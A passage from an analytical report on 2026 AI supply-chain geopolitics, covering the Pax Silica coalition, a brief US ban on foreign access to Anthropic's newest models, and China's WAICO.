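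The Dutch government calls this "unacceptable between partners". Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill and would consider countermeasures if it passed, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state-media article that relays Bloomberg and Reuters. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" (*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, People's Daily Online, 2026).

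McGuire says the December text is softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that companies may now sell to China. One concession helps South Korea by exempting foreign companies' existing factories in China, including those of Samsung and SK hynix, from the new tool controls (부산일보, *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외*, 2026, in Korean). South Korea, which never adopted the 2023 controls, would keep a protection for its main interest in China, while the Netherlands, which did adopt them, would lose some of its control over ASML's sales.

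European governments defeated a similar American measure in 1982 by ordering their companies to ignore it. The Dutch would find that harder today because ASML makes its machines' light sources in San Diego, and Washington could block the export of those parts.

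## Case study: Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain partnership

Pax Silica is the US government's main attempt to build a standing group of partners around control of the AI supply chain. The State Department runs it, and Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed it. The Commerce Department writes the chip export rules separately. This separation makes it easier to judge how much membership benefits a country, because researchers can compare what the country signed with the State Department to how the Commerce Department then treated it.

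### What the Declaration says

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is only a page or two long but covers nearly everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips, cables and models. In cautious language, the signatories "encourage" joint projects, "seek" ways to make supply chains secure and "intend" to cooperate more closely on economic and national security. The closest the text comes to offering a benefit is a promise that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. It never defines a trusted partner, so a signatory can't be sure that it counts as one. The signatories also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices, which is the closest they come to accepting a duty. China is the obvious target, although the text names no country.

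The Declaration has no procedure for admitting a state, no voting rule, no penalty for ignoring it and no clause on leaving. It also provides no staff or budget, so it would score at most two out of five on the measure of formal structure that Guey and colleagues applied to AI bodies. The *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), which Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information issued two days after the signing, calls the text "non-binding".

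Without a voting rule, whoever organises the work makes most of the decisions. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the transcript of a public interview with Helberg in January, strongly suggests that this is the United States. Asked whether partners might make agreements without the United States, Helberg replied that it was "involved in everything" and that the others wanted it to be. His main reason was that most of the supply chain's final customers are American companies such as Nvidia and Apple. All the members would discuss policy together, but projects would start between two or a few governments, and the United States would extend the successful ones to the rest.

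Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, calls this a hub-and-spoke model and considers its flexibility a strength. The model also means each partner negotiates mostly with Washington. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could together withhold a great deal from American chip designers, but the Declaration gives them no procedure for bargaining as a group.

Members can leave Pax Silica at any time without breaking a rule, and Washington can just as easily stop inviting them. Signatories therefore lack the protection against expulsion that, in Davis and Pratt's account, makes admission a convincing reward.

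### From seven signatories to 25

Published counts differ because the list was changing and because some writers confuse two texts that governments signed in the same week of June 2026. The figures below match the most reliable sources.

| Date | Signatories of the Declaration | New since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | 7 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States |
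| Mid-January 2026 | 9 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| 20 February | 10 | India |
| Early May | 14 | Finland, Norway, the Philippines, Sweden |
| End of June | 24 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and one other |
| August | 25 | Italy |

Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that nine new parties joined at the June summit in Washington, for a total of 22. According to MLex, the State Department's own list had ten new names that week, which brings the total to 24. A caption in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) gives the same figure. Italy then brings the total to 25, which matches ITIF's count for August. Longer lists that also include El Salvador, Paraguay and Portugal total 27, probably because they include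 states that signed only the other text. Bean also counts Taiwan, which has signed nothing.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

The other text is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually known as the AI Opportunity Statement. Thirty-five countries and regions signed it, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). Only 24 had signed the Declaration by then, so at least eleven of the 35 were outside Pax Silica. Bahrain was one of them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), though the same article mistakenly counts all 35 signatories as Pax Silica members.

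The statement covers AI policy more than supply. Signatories support rules that "advance technological innovation and promote investment", plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will "explore opportunities" to export AI technology together. They also intend to widen access to compute and support both open and closed models.

The statement does not mention strict regulation or include any request that governments repeal or delay a law, so a country with a demanding AI law could sign without changing anything. That helps to explain how Washington got 35 signatures. MLex's summary, that the signatories prefer growth to strict regulation, goes further than the text. The contrast came from Helberg, who told the summit that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction.

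### Does entry follow capability or alignment?

According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (spring 2026), Pax Silica differs from earlier American coalitions because it selects members for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Israel and Britain design them, Australia has minerals, Singapore is a hub for shipping and data, Sweden makes 5G equipment, and the Gulf states have energy and money. The article expected any new members to supply something the coalition lacked.

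The list of members is a weak test of this claim, because almost every country has something to offer. The June entrants included Chile with its copper and lithium, Panama with its canal and Greece with its merchant fleet. The states that stayed out or joined late are better evidence of what entry requires.

India was neither a signatory nor a guest at the launch. The American ambassador announced in January that it would be invited, and it signed on 20 February, the last day of its AI summit. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) rates India's industrial capability as modest in nearly all the hardware that AI needs, and that capability cannot have changed much in the ten weeks after the launch. India's relations with Washington had changed, because the two governments had just reached an interim trade deal with unusually strict rules on where goods come from. Bean's *Pax Silica Will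 Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, written soon after the launch, had listed India among the worrying omissions and urged Trump to sign that kind of deal. Helberg has called tariffs "probably our biggest source of leverage" in building the coalition, so a country in a tariff dispute with Washington had a reason to sign that was unrelated to chips.

Canada is a NATO ally with minerals, cheap electricity and a long record in AI research, so both its capability and its formal alliances predict membership. It attended the launch as a guest, and Philippine Daily Mirror's *U.S. Launches Pax Silica Initiative to Secure Global AI Supply Chains* reported that American officials were talking to it about joining. It had not signed by August. In the meantime, Trump had withdrawn Canada's invitation to the Board of Peace, his group of states for Gaza. Mexico, where factories assemble many of the AI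 servers that Americans buy, was not even a guest at the launch. Brazil has some of the world's largest reserves of rare earths but has not signed, while Argentina, whose president is a close ally of Trump, has. In most of these cases, it is unclear whether Washington did not invite the country or its government declined.

These cases suggest that being on good terms with the current American administration matters more than having a treaty with the United States. That is a narrower kind of alignment than the alliances in Davis's work, although Davis and Pratt found that ties to the largest economy matter a great deal. The members don't have to be on good terms with each other. Helberg told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar had never before signed the same document within one framework, and presented this as proof that supply chains matter more than ideology.

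Capability still matters for some countries. Washington kept asking the Netherlands to sign, probably because of ASML, even though the Dutch preferred to remain a partner without signing. Taiwan's capability got it included, but not as a signatory. In January Helberg credited the group with about 76% of the world's chipmaking capacity, a share that is difficult to reach without counting Taiwan.

The test also seems to depend on what a country would handle. In the Hudson interview, a journalist asked whether mineral-rich countries with good relations with China, such as Kazakhstan and Indonesia, were too uncommitted to join. Helberg answered that they probably weren't, because minerals are "just not that sensitive". He rejected a "purity test" for past dealings with China, but said that partners would have to adopt "pretty strict standards" and submit to checks. Kazakhstan signed in June,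 and its simultaneous place in WAICO later tested this tolerance.

The European Commission signed the Declaration on behalf of the EU, which had seemed the least likely entrant. Five months earlier, in January, Helberg had said that the US and the EU "deeply diverge" on AI and software, and that this was the biggest obstacle to working together on economic security. The Commission's announcement cites supply chains and opportunities for European business as the reasons for signing, presents the signature alongside a new law to strengthen European chipmaking, and does not mention AI regulation. Agreement about AI rules was evidently not a condition for signing. Keeping the language on regulation in a separate statement may have helped, because a government could sign the Declaration and ignore the statement.

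### Money announced and money spent

Governments and commentators have linked large sums to Pax Silica, but little of this money can be shown to have been paid out. After US public funding is announced, Congress still has to appropriate the money, an agency has to obligate it by signing a grant or contract, and the Treasury has to pay it out.

| Project | What officials announced | Position by mid-November 2026 |
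|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million in American foreign assistance | No appropriation or spending established |
| Cargo checks in Panama | Up to $50 million | Applications closed, no award established |
| Zone in the Philippines | $70 billion of investment over ten years | A projection |
| Zone in Kazakhstan | A plan for a joint zone to secure minerals | No sum announced at the June summit |
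| Foundry School | A curriculum developed with Stanford University | No sum announced at the June summit |

The entries on the fund and on Panama come from Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026). In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and would work with Congress to allocate the money. Private investors and partners' state funds would add more, and Bean names Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati company Mubadala as the proposed investors. The American share is less than the price of one of ASML's newest EUV machines, so the fund depends on these contributions. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) also promises support "through investments" but gives no figure.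 If these investors pay, the partners will have provided much of the capital for a programme that Washington leads.

The Panama project, called Pax Pass, would speed up the shipment of AI-related goods. Shippers would get approval in advance, software would combine cargo manifests with customs declarations to estimate the risk of each shipment, and cryptographic records would confirm what was in it. The State Department invited applications on 12 August and closed them eight days later. Its public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0 while the department spoke of up to $50 million, a discrepancy that Bureaucracy Times does not treat as proof of anything improper. The same money would have to cover any expansion to other countries. (Bean's figure of $50 billion looks like a slip.)

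Panama would get faster traffic and perhaps more of it. The United States could see who is shipping chips and minerals through one of the world's main canals, which, as Bean notes, could help it enforce export controls. Whoever sets the criteria for a trusted shipper would have real influence over the terms of access, and the State Department left applicants to propose the technical standards. The second phase may include Indonesia, which has not signed the Declaration. If Indonesia is included, the benefit will not be a club good in Buchanan's sense, because a non-signatory will share it.

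Members also receive what the State Department calls "concierge" help with buying American AI products, which makes them better-served customers. The Atlantic Council notes that foreign companies appear unable to join the groups that bid under the American AI Exports Program, so a Korean or Swedish firm cannot easily become a seller there. The arrangement may become more equal, because Helberg has promised that the United States and its partners will issue joint invitations to bid on ports, railways and data links, according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

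### The Philippine zone

The largest project is an industrial zone at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. On 16 April 2026, Helberg announced the Philippines' entry into Pax Silica and the State Department published its plan for the 16.2-square-kilometre site. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* cites a forecast, given at a Philippine Senate hearing in August, that the zone would bring about 200,000 direct jobs and $70 billion of investment over a decade. That is $350,000 per job, which might suit electronics assembly but not data centres, which need far more capital per job. According to the article, the United States and its allies will also have a stronger reason to defend the sea routes around the Philippines against China if the zone becomes important to the supply chain.

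The harm would fall mainly on people near the site. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that more than 70 organisations have formed a Network Opposed to Pax Silica and that tens of thousands of people were protesting by November. They fear that the zone will strain scarce water and electricity and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government estimates that it could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, about as much as 450,000 people using 200 litres each. Others object to losing farmland, or expect the country to keep exporting raw ore while the more valuable work stays abroad. The trade ministry responds that the foreign companies will have to pay for the damage they cause.

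Philippine and American officials have also given conflicting accounts of whose law would apply. In May Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency developing the site, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said the Philippine government had refused and that Philippine law would apply. A week later Helberg denied that the United States had sought immunity and said it only wanted legal certainty for investors.

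### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 Helberg gathered ten governments at a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco, where they signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarises the text. It commits the ten to protect two kinds of assets. One is sensitive technology, including materials, software and know-how whose theft could give a hostile state a military advantage or undue economic leverage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks, communications systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The text also proposes five working groups:

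- policies that favour innovation;
- the adoption of AI across the economy;
- supply-chain cooperation;
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs;
- security and resilience.

Much of this follows Helberg's January agenda. He said the members needed a shared understanding of what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and he promised working groups, a common approach to AI policy and action against dumping. All of these appear in some form in the November text. This is reasonable evidence that the US influenced the text, but weaker evidence that its partners did not, because the drafts are not public and the partners may have wanted the same things.

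The ten are the first ten states to sign the original Declaration. India, left out in December, joined them by signing in February. Sweden, which signed 25 days after India, and the Netherlands, which signed in June, were not among the ten. The date of signature predicts membership in this inner circle better than capability or formal alliances do, and the retreat's name suggests that this was the intention. A group chosen for capability would surely have included the Netherlands, the home of ASML, and one chosen for formal alliances would have included Germany and Norway before Qatar.

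Signing early could give a government real influence if the working groups draw up the lists of technologies to protect. Chipmaking machines, the Netherlands' most important export, would be near the top of any such list, and other governments would have written it. The groups' powers are still undefined. Bureaucracy Times observes that the declaration does not settle how governments will carry out its commitments, and enforcement is still left to national law.

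The circle may also widen quickly. On 16 November Bloomberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days, according to Maxwell. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still referred to the United States and nine participants on 25 November, and Bureaucracy Times listed the same ten on 3 December. Unless the three signed without attracting attention, the inner circle still had ten members in early December. If they join before the working groups start drafting, they will have lost little by signing late.

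### The case against and the case for

Bean reports that critics find Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about whom it admits. The evidence supports most of these criticisms. The initiative's work ranges from mineral refining to a Stanford curriculum, and Helberg himself says that the United States is involved in everything. Bean's earlier article adds that officials rushed to prepare the launch, and that in the same week Washington announced it would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. That decision made the initiative less appealing to partners that had accepted limits on their own sales to China. Bean also thought it understandable that partners had little confidence in the United States staying committed, since investments in mines and chip factories often take five to ten years and the Trump administration had three years left.

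Science and Technology Daily calls the San Francisco group "an exclusive small circle" that politicises the supply chain. The newspaper speaks for the government the coalition targets, but "exclusive" is accurate, since most Pax Silica members were outside the group.

A defender can reply that the lack of legal force made the partnership possible. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months, whereas the Council of Europe's AI convention had one ratification nearly two years after it opened for signature. Israel and Qatar would probably not have ratified a treaty together. The Atlantic Council sees two other advantages: Pax Silica covers minerals, chips, energy and data centres in one initiative, where earlier US administrations used separate groups, and it does not rank partners, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, whose ranking annoyed India, Singapore and the Emirates.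 The San Francisco Declaration has since introduced a milder ranking, with those three countries at the top.

Bean still considers Pax Silica the best available vehicle for American technology policy, but found few tangible results after the June summit. Bean wanted to see investment contracts, mineral purchases or money from Congress by the partnership's first anniversary in December 2026. A US Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, but the request is in an explanatory statement, which is not a law and provides no funds.

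### What partners have changed

Signing has had no visible effect on access to chips. The Emirati company G42 got its permit for Blackwell chips two months before the Emirates joined, and Emirati buyers still needed licences a year later. The Commerce Department put Singapore, a founder, on its list of diversion risks four days after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. Poland had not signed anything by August, yet its companies can buy the same chips without a licence. Congress considered a bill to override Dutch decisions about ASML even though the Netherlands had signed. Signatories might have fared worse if they had stayed out, but the export rules do not match the list of members.

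Helberg told the Financial Times that Israel and the Emirates, which have used American technology to build strong AI sectors, are a "counterexample" to the charge that Pax Silica serves only American interests. They are a good example of what American technology can do for a small country, but both were doing well before Pax Silica existed, so their success can't show what joining it added.

As far as outsiders can tell, the United States decides who joins. The American ambassador announced India's invitation, and Helberg announced the Philippines' entry and most of the June entries. No partner is known to have successfully sponsored a candidate or blocked one. Israel may have had reason to object to Qatar, but Qatar joined a month after Israel did.

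If Bingcang's account is right, the clearest case of a partner getting its way is the Philippine government's refusal to let American law govern the zone. But its power to refuse came from its authority over the land, and it could have refused the same request from any foreign investor, in or out of a coalition. The refusal may have been easier because Washington wanted its first big project to succeed, but that leverage also came from what the Philippines had to offer.

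The Emirates have tried to shape a rule that other Pax Silica countries would follow. In February 2026, a month after the Emirates signed, the Emirati company G42 proposed a system that would use cryptographic records, instead of occasional audits, to show continuously where American chips are, who controls them and what they are doing. G42 offered it as a model for other members. Middle East AI News credits the Emirates with helping to shape the partnership's rules before they are final, but no other member is known to have adopted the system. It could matter a great deal to a state whose politics Washington does not fully trust, because it gives American officials something to check. If the working group on security and resilience makes it the standard, the Emirates will have shaped a rule for countries that produce far more of the supply chain.

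## Case study: cutting allies off from the strongest models

Signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration say they will try to give trusted partners access to AI technology. On 12 June 2026, when 14 states had signed it, the US government barred foreign nationals everywhere from using two of the strongest AI models. It made no exception for the other signatories, NATO members or any other ally. The 18-day ban is the most direct test so far of whether belonging to an American coalition protects a country's access to frontier models.

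### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and anyone could buy access to it. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

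Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Dario Amodei arrived at 5:21 that Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even an employee in its own offices. Officials said they feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

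| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Any customer | A small group of cyber defenders |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | American organisations on a government-approved list |
| 1 July | Any customer | The approved American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Anthropic disputes that the danger justified the order. It says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws, and that the Commerce Department's testers considered Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

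The administration's political dispute with Anthropic may have contributed too. The company had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. But the dispute can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers that month at the government's request (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

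### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS privately tell a company that it needs a licence if a product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Just Security notes that the department has fairly regularly sent such private letters to stop chip exports to China. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

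It is also doubtful that using a model hosted on its developer's computers counts as an export. A user sends a request and gets a reply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never receives the model's weights or source code, and BIS has traditionally taken "releasing" technology to mean transferring something like that. BIS has also issued opinions since 2009 that remote access is not an export, and these still stood in June.

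The government's best reply is probably that rival developers can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. In response, the Harvard essay compares distillation to working back from the machine-readable version of a program to its source code. A patient engineer can do that, yet the rules do not treat giving the machine-readable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

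An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the question may stay open until there is another order.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that a letter like Lutnick's does not need approval from the departments of State, Defense or Energy (S&P Global, 2026). So the State Department officials who recruit partners for Pax Silica with the prospect of access had no formal say when another department withdrew that access.

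### Why a hosted model gives different leverage from a chip

Foreign buyers who fear a ban on chip exports can stockpile chips, which keep working after deliveries stop, but they can't stockpile access to a hosted model. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access on the day the letter arrived.

A developer can also watch how customers use a hosted model. Automated filters check requests to Fable 5, and Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Nvidia does not normally receive comparable data from its chips, a gap that G42's proposed tracking system is meant to fill. This visibility is a drawback for a foreign government. If its cyber agency uses Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in the national power grid, an American company's servers will hold the findings, at least for a while. Anthropic has also promised to tell US officials about significant patterns of misuse.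 A hosted model therefore allows both of Farrell and Newman's effects, the panopticon and the chokepoint.

Governments can also grant access to one organisation at a time. Lutnick's letter of 26 June came with a list of approved organisations, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Chip licences can also name a buyer, but the buyer may resell the chips or rent them out.

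The order of 12 June was much cruder than that, because Americans lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. This domestic impact and opposition make a threat to repeat the order less believable. If American developers find a reliable way to verify nationality, a future order could spare American users, which would reduce domestic pressure to lift it.

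Leverage over models may also fade faster than leverage over chips. At the start of June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as its earlier Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Customers can often switch to a rival model within days, whereas no one has yet replaced ASML. A government that has downloaded a published model can also keep using it whatever the US government decides.

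### Project Glasswing: the company nominates, the government can object

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving cyber defenders early access to its strongest models, began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. They used Mythos Preview to search their own software and soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each partner in the next group had to meet the company's security requirements, and a successful attack on its software had to be potentially catastrophic. For most partners, this meant that an attack could harm more than 100 million people. Anthropic published no condition about a partner's nationality or its government's alliances.

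The US government was involved from early on. In mid-April Anthropic said it would give British banks access to Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that around the end of April the White House told Anthropic it opposed adding about 70 organisations. One reported objection was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all. Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

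On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, twice as many as the White House had objected to. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that they included Samsung and NATO. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to join. The White House's objection seems to have delayed the expansion by about a month without making it smaller. Officials may have changed who was on the list, but Anthropic has not named any candidates it dropped.

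After the June order, the government kept its influence over access even once its legal veto had ended. Lutnick's announcement of 30 June, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the licence requirement for both models. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government about the rest, at home and abroad. At the beginning of July, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier was still hoping to intensify talks about access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

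Kessler's testimony suggests why a company would wait for approval that the law no longer required. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary procedure in which developers show officials a new model up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the procedure.

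The Shapley value roughly measures how this divides power over admissions. If an applicant needs the consent of one company and the US government, each of them has half the power. If a second American company offers an equally good model, the applicant needs the government and either company. The government's consent is then the one that secures admission in four of the six possible orders of consent, so its share rises to 2/3, and each company's share falls to 1/6. Competition between American laboratories therefore strengthens the US government until an equally good model appears outside its jurisdiction. The applicant's own government has no share in either case.

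Anthropic also obeyed within hours an order that it publicly opposed, which supports Farrell and Newman over Weymouth on who holds the leverage.

### The summit at Évian

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were offline. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset" about losing access. On the last day the leaders had lunch with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the heads of smaller AI companies from the other G7 countries and India.

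President Emmanuel Macron, the host, called it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist". According to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, he warned that American AI companies could lose value if they turned access off like a light switch, and said France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. The National (2026) reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz also wanted close coordination with Washington, but admitted that Europe had to catch up.

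India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke about access more than dependence. According to his office's website (PMIndia, 2026), he said that all democratic countries should have AI models that can protect their critical information infrastructure, and that the benefits should reach the Global South. India had signed the Pax Silica Declaration four months earlier, but Modi still had to ask for access.

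Altman proposed an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing models, analyse their risks impartially and give governments a place to cooperate. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) reports that Amodei and Hassabis joined him in warning that companies should not govern such systems alone. Such a forum could give other countries some say over how developers test models, but it would not by itself oblige Washington to let those countries use a model that had passed.

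Macron had also discussed with Amodei how to reach European users through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The leaders discussed such a scheme but did not adopt it. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* adds that the partners could have been countries or companies, a choice that mattered to allies. If countries qualified, alliance with the United States might bring something like a right of access. A scheme for companies would be much like Project Glasswing, and a French hospital group might gain access without the French government having any say over the terms.

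The leaders adopted nine joint statements, which Macron listed at the close in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026). None was about access to models. In the most relevant paragraph, from the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers to keep discussing the risks of AI and asked cyber experts to share more information. In the same statement, they called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage mainly about energy. Macron said the leaders had also agreed to build a platform where democracies would develop common standards, and that ministers would meet in September to finish the work. It is unclear whether that meeting settled anything about access.

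Lutnick lifted the controls 13 days after the summit, so the allies' complaints may have helped. But a domestic explanation is better documented. Lutnick credited progress in the government's talks with Anthropic, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American.

### What allies did afterwards

The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, too short for many organisations to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. A lasting effect would have to come from governments paying for substitutes because they feared another cut-off.

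In European governments' first visible move after the ban, the EU and several of its members signed the Pax Silica Declaration in the second half of June, while the controls were still in force. The ban did not put them off joining, but officials had presumably prepared the signatures for months, so they don't show that it made Europeans keener to join. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that the attitude was to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where possible, and "build around what we can't".

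The EU also sent a delegation to Washington to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", presumably because the Commission expected Washington to raise it. In the meantime the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which gave it a second supplier, though one also subject to the US government.

Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help to set controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". The Emirates had joined Pax Silica in January.

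Claims about spending need more care. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) cites European programmes worth hundreds of billions of dollars as evidence that G7 members want independence from American technology. But the EU launched one of them, InvestAI, in February 2025, and France's PROQCIMA, a quantum-computing programme, dates from 2024. The Commission's plans for more home-grown AI also predate the June order. Macron promised extra money after the order, but money actually spent would be much better evidence.

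Allies could also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios reported at the end of June that Chinese open-weight models rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model for general use before Fable 5. A government could therefore already have done without the newest American models for many tasks, though probably not for the most advanced cyber defence. The statements governments made in June and July don't show whether they switched.

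Usage records might show whether Europeans switched models because of the outage or because they feared dependence. Americans lost Fable 5 on the same day, so they are a natural comparison group. If both groups moved to other models in June and came back in July, they were only reacting to the outage. If Europeans moved further towards open-weight models than Americans did and stayed with them after 1 July, fear of dependence would be the more likely reason. Even then, a researcher would have to account for how quickly open-weight models were improving.

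## Case study: the Shanghai organisation and the states that join both sides

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and Pax Silica have nearly opposite formal structures. WAICO has a treaty, a headquarters and an open invitation to every state, while Pax Silica has a short declaration and admits whichever states the United States wants. Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks in the summer of 2026, and the US State Department then drafted a letter telling governments that they could not belong to both. The episode is a rare chance to see whether keeping ties with rival coalitions, known as hedging, gives a state influence or only a second set of suppliers.

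### From a speech to 38 founding members

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. The conference released an action plan the same day that called AI "an international public good" (Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). President Xi Jinping raised the subject at the APEC summit that November, and by June 2026 the government was speeding up its preparations (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). No other government had formally announced that it would join.

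On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the signatories besides China were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones. Official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the next day, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments were evidently willing to attend the conference but not to sign the agreement.

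Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that the total had reached 38 by 19 August. The Chinese foreign ministry still listed 38 founding members in November, so nearly all the growth came within a fortnight, unless states that join later no longer count as founders.

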